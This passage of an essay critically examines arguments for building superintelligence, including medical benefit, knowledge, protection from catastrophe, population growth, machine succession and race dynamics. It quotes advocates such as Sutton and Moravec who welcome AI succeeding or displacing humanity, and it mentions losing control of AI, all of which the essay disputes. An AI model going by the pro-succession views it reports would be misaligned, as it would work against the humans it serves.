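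There are good reasons to put the question off. Most sick people already know what they want to live for, and their illness prevents them from doing it. A woman who dies of motor neurone disease at 35 loses her work, her games and her children's weddings, so a cure would protect her purposes along with her life. It would also be presumptuous for a technology company to tell the people it had cured how to spend their time. Nor is there an agreed answer now. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, what people would be for after superintelligence, Kokotajlo said he would still want his children to be good and wise, and then asked what Douthat thought humanity's purpose was at present. Wisdom of Crowds, which recounts the exchange, argues that putting the question off may be a mistake, because people's idea of what life is for affects which tools they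 build. That is plausible, but it is not a good reason to leave someone in pain.

So the defence works for a medicine, and for any AI that does a medicine's job, such as designing drugs or reading scans, because these leave people free to do other things. It also works against anyone who would keep a disease going to give doctors worthwhile work.

It works less well for a system that could take over everything else too. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease ease the tremor and stiffness but make certain patients gamble compulsively. A doctor who prescribes one has to warn the patient that it might change what he cares about, though she doesn't have to tell him what to live for, and he can stop taking it. People who want to build superintelligence have a similar duty, because it could end the need for the work, skill and care that many people now live for. A list of cures doesn't fulfil that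 duty, though it demands much less than a theory of the good life.

Nobody gave such a warning about electricity or the printing press, and nobody could have, as the defender may point out. But those inventions spread over decades, and people had time to get used to them. Lederman points out that his generation's grandparents adjusted to the washing machine, the dishwasher and air conditioning one by one, whereas Amodei expects a century of change in a decade or less. It seems reasonable to ask AI companies to do what doctors do when they can't predict a drug's side effects, which is to start with a low dose, watch what happens and make sure they can stop.

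The comparison with medicine also implies a limit on how capable the AI needs to be. If superintelligence is only for relieving suffering, any capability beyond what that requires has no purpose, so the defender should be content with AI C in the table and oppose building D. Someone who still wants D must want it for another reason, such as knowledge, expansion into space or the creation of minds that will succeed us.

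## Judging the reasons that do not rest on need

Some people would still want superintelligence if nobody were ill, poor or overworked. They hope it would expand knowledge, protect humanity from other disasters, make room for a vastly larger population, or take over from us. Others think that creating it would be a magnificent achievement. Any of these reasons might explain why AI should become far more capable than treating patients requires. But their advocates have more to prove, because people who agree that a child with leukaemia is badly off may disagree about whether the galaxy should contain more minds.

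### Knowledge for its own sake

Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk merged xAI with SpaceX in February 2026, he said the mission was to make "a sentient sun to understand the Universe". The argument behind such a mission is that understanding is good in itself and that human brains will never understand some things. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suggests that quantum physics hints at those limits, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century.

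The pursuit of knowledge does explain why AI should go far beyond human ability, because there may always be more to understand. But if knowledge is good only when people understand it, a theory that no human can follow adds very little. If knowledge is good whoever has it, an advocate has to show that the AI really understands, and explain why people should risk their lives for insights they will never share.

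Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error), wants to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings with more of it, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022). In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that we understand an intelligence we design, whereas we make children without knowing how their minds work. That isn't true of today's leading models, whose makers have to study them after training to find out how they work. Building a superintelligence the same way would be weak evidence that anyone had understood intelligence.

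### Protection from other disasters

Five of the podcast speakers studied by Koçak and colleagues argued that AI is more likely to prevent humanity's destruction than to cause it, because we face threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and AI can help with problems beyond human ability. That conclusion doesn't follow without comparing the risk from those threats with the risk from AI.

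In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made rough guesses at the risks of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and AI at 1 in 10. The three dangers the speakers named add up to about 3.5%. If superintelligence removed all three, protection alone would justify building it only if doing so carried a risk below about 3.5%. Ord's figure for AI is nearly three times that. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is much more likely than Ord does could accept a higher risk, but would have to show that vaccines, arms control and less powerful AI wouldn't provide most of the protection.

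Protection is a reason to go beyond human ability only as far as the threats require. It also works badly when the threat is AI itself. Musk once planned to settle Mars so that people there could survive a catastrophe on Earth. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Hassabis pointed out to him in 2012 that a hostile superintelligence could follow the settlers there.

Four of the podcast speakers suggested that AI could carry life and the human legacy into space even if everyone on Earth died, perhaps by preserving our knowledge and DNA in a time capsule. That might be worth doing, but it would not protect anybody.

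### A vastly larger population

Bostrom's argument about possible future people gives another reason to want advanced technology. Space has room for an enormous number of good lives, and computers might support many more minds than planets could. If each additional good life makes the world better, creating those lives would do far more good than curing every disease on Earth.

But the new minds in a larger population wouldn't need to be more intelligent than ordinary people. Superintelligence would be needed only to design the spacecraft and computers, and only if humans with less powerful AI could never manage it. They would have a long time to try, since most stars will last for billions of years.

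Because it adds up welfare, the argument could also favour replacing the people already here. *Eigenism* (2026) points out that digital minds might need fewer resources than humans and be easier to keep happy. Suppose the resources that support one person with a welfare of 10 could support a hundred digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. Replacing the person would raise the total from 10 to 100, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else.

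*Eigenism* responds that new minds come to matter through their connections with a community, so creating more of them isn't enough. This view avoids the replacement, but it seems to imply that a hermit matters less than a popular neighbour. An advocate of expansion could instead forbid replacing anyone and add new minds only where nobody lives. She would still have to show that digital minds feel anything, since computers without experiences would add no welfare.

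### Minds that succeed us

The longest-standing case for machine successors comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would carry on our culture without us and that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he called such machines a "worthy successor" and expected them to surpass people within about fifty years.

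Moravec's plan was kinder to humans than the word "usurped" implies. People would stay on Earth and live on taxes paid by robot companies. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligence would have to give up the legal rights of a human and leave, because he thought such growth too dangerous for Earth. In space, beings would probably eat neighbours that failed to keep up. He expected most survivors to behave decently because a good reputation would benefit them, but this competition selects beings for their ability to survive, whether or not they are worthy of anything.

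Sutton told Patel that succession, by AI or by people enhanced with it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

These steps are a forecast, and even a correct forecast wouldn't make succession good. The forecast is also less certain than Sutton thinks. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, so the lack of one doesn't make every technology unstoppable.

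Sutton argues separately that people should welcome succession. He sees designed minds as a great new stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and says we can choose to regard them as our offspring and be proud of them. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) similarly compares them to descendants who settle in space and argues that we have no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

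Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and we would not want to hand the future to them. This is a strong answer because even among humans, kinship is not enough to justify handing over the future. Parents try to give their children good values, and they would worry about a child who was very powerful and cruel. Sutton answered that humanity's record is pretty bad, so he is open to change. But a bad record is a reason to want something better, and a successor could be worse.

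Succession explains better than the other aims why AI should go far beyond us, since there would be little point in handing the world to minds no better than our own. Its burden of proof is also heavy, because an advocate has to show that the successors would have lives worth living, that their values would be good by some standard we have reason to accept, and that people agree to the handover. Sutton accepted in the interview that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his view, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

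The idea is no longer confined to a few academics. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes his post of 5 October 2026, which calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. Many readers took this as approval of replacing humanity. It could also mean that humans and superintelligence would both spread, but a bootloader is an odd comparison for anyone who expects people to keep an important role.

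### Creation as an achievement

Sutton also thinks people should approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, talk abstract, in *The future of AI*). We can admire the makers of a cathedral without asking what need it met, and creating a mind greater than our own might be the most impressive thing anyone ever did.

We can't decide whether to do something by how impressive it would be. The first atomic bomb was a brilliant achievement, but that doesn't mean it was right to build it. A climber who attempts a dangerous mountain for glory risks mostly her own life, while the makers of a superintelligence would risk everyone's life for glory that would go mostly to them.

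Pride may also be a better reason to build the first AGI than to build the systems that come after it. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs, and Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The further AI goes beyond human ability, the more of the work earlier AIs will probably have done, and the less of the achievement will belong to people.

### Humans who serve ants

An AI that existed only to meet human needs might itself be a waste of a great mind. Conitzer's chapter on ants is a good way to examine this, though he wrote it to show how hard it would be to give a superintelligence sensible instructions. He imagines a series of memoirs by humans whose purpose is to do what ants want.

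| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never develop science, and have no idea what to do when disease kills the colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world, but only give the ants information | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
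| Study the world, but act only in ways ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not make a drug, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They take over other planets to keep the ants safe |
| What they judge the ants would want if they understood more | A council argues about it and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

In the first story the ants lose. Their servants could have saved them, but only by learning things no ant would have thought to ask for. An AI that never developed beyond our present requests might fail us in the same way. This is a good argument for letting an AI do open-ended research, though the research would still be for our benefit.

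The story about other planets has the opposite problem, because the need for safety has no natural limit. There is always another meteorite to guard against, so a need for perfect safety could justify using the whole galaxy to provide it. People can avoid this by deciding how much safety is enough, as they do when they build a flood wall.

It is harder to say whether the humans in the first story lose anything. They are content and remember their days of spearing anteaters as good and busy. Most readers will still pity them, because we know about the music and mathematics they never had. Conitzer warns that this sympathy may not carry over to AI, and he argues neither for nor against freeing a superintelligence that serves us.

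Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. Moravec thought robots could enjoy the role, and compared them to worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers. The mothers are a poor comparison, since most have lives and wishes of their own. If scientists bred people who loved laundry and wanted nothing else, many of us would think the scientists had wronged them, even if they were happy. Sutton would presumably agree, since he holds that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

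If an AI has no experiences, it loses nothing by being kept as a servant, though people might miss discoveries they would have valued. If it does have experiences, confining it may be a serious wrong. That would be a reason to treat it well once it exists, or not to create it for service. It would not be a reason to create it, because a mind that never exists has no talents to develop.

This makes it harder to promise that AI will be both a tireless servant and a worthy successor, since the first promise is easiest to defend if the AI's own life doesn't matter and the second depends on its life mattering a great deal.

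### Motives and justifications

A justification for superintelligence is a reason why building it would be good, while a motive is what makes someone build it. Critics argue that profit, national rivalry and the desire for power motivate its makers more than any benefit they describe.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) calls talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". He argues that the people who warn most loudly about it are often the ones building it. Their warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires vast investment, little regulation and control by a few people. Meanwhile, he argues, the public pays less attention to present harms, such as algorithms that dictate a warehouse worker's every movement.

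One of his examples partly counts against him. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strictest duties on the most powerful models, so talk of future danger brought the leading companies some regulation as well as prestige. (Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.)

Musk's "sentient sun" is a simpler case of mixed motives. heise online's *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* observed that such a grand mission could help SpaceX sell its shares, and DW described the merger as part of his effort to dominate the markets for rockets and AI.

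One can test the critics' claim against what companies do. A company that mainly wanted to cure disease would probably put much of its money into laboratories and trials, and settle for a less powerful AI if that was enough. One that mainly wanted profit or power would build the most general system it could, as fast as its rivals, and keep going after it had met any particular need. The leading companies behave more like the second. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that sincerely believed general AI was the quickest way to a cure might behave the same way.

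The arguments may be sound even if the critics are right about motives. Insulin keeps people alive whether or not its manufacturer is greedy. People who welcome an AI successor can make the same reply. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that their belief spreads because it makes our replacement seem heroic or inevitable, which relieves the pain of thinking about AI's dangers. Even if that is why it spreads, the belief may be correct, so we still have to examine the reasons for it.

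Motives matter when outsiders have to trust the builder. If a company has private evidence that its model is safe, its interest in selling the model is a reason to ask for independent checks. A company's motives also help predict what it will do later. One that wants profit may develop a cure and then charge more than most patients can pay, in which case the benefits would not reach many of the people whose needs were used to justify the risk.

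### "If we do not, others will"

Many builders fall back on the argument that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, and that it would be worse if the rival got there first, so they should hurry. This is a reason to be first, but not a reason for superintelligence to exist. Two countries could race to build it even if each would prefer that nobody did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values getting a safe superintelligence first at 100, nobody building one at 80, a rival getting a safe one first at 60, and catastrophe at 0. A race gives each side an even chance of winning and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the rival builds alone, it can take more care, which lowers the risk to 10%.

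- Race: 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 56
- Stay out, and the rival builds anyway: 0.9 × 60 = 54
- Stay out, and the rival does too: 80

Racing is slightly better than not racing if the rival is certain to build superintelligence. But a country that is unsure should race only if it is more than 92% confident that the rival will build, because racing gives up the chance that nobody does. The argument for racing therefore depends on good evidence about what the rival will do.

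For the United States, the rival is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing towards superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. Washington has also let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision if the two countries were racing.

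This evidence is stronger on the Chinese government's strategy than on Chinese companies, which could build superintelligence without a national plan. A government might also hide its intentions. But Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel forced to race if it thinks America is racing, so the argument for racing China could help turn China into a rival.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race between America and China to build superintelligence: America might lose, the race might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of what they build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. That would be a good use of a lead, but Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and America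 would slow down for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to slow down.

Some people inside the companies have stopped looking for a reason to build superintelligence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that "we cannot stop at this point". His company would probably carry on if he resigned. But if enough of his colleagues share his preference and keep working only because they expect everyone else to, they are helping to make the outcome inevitable.

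The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.
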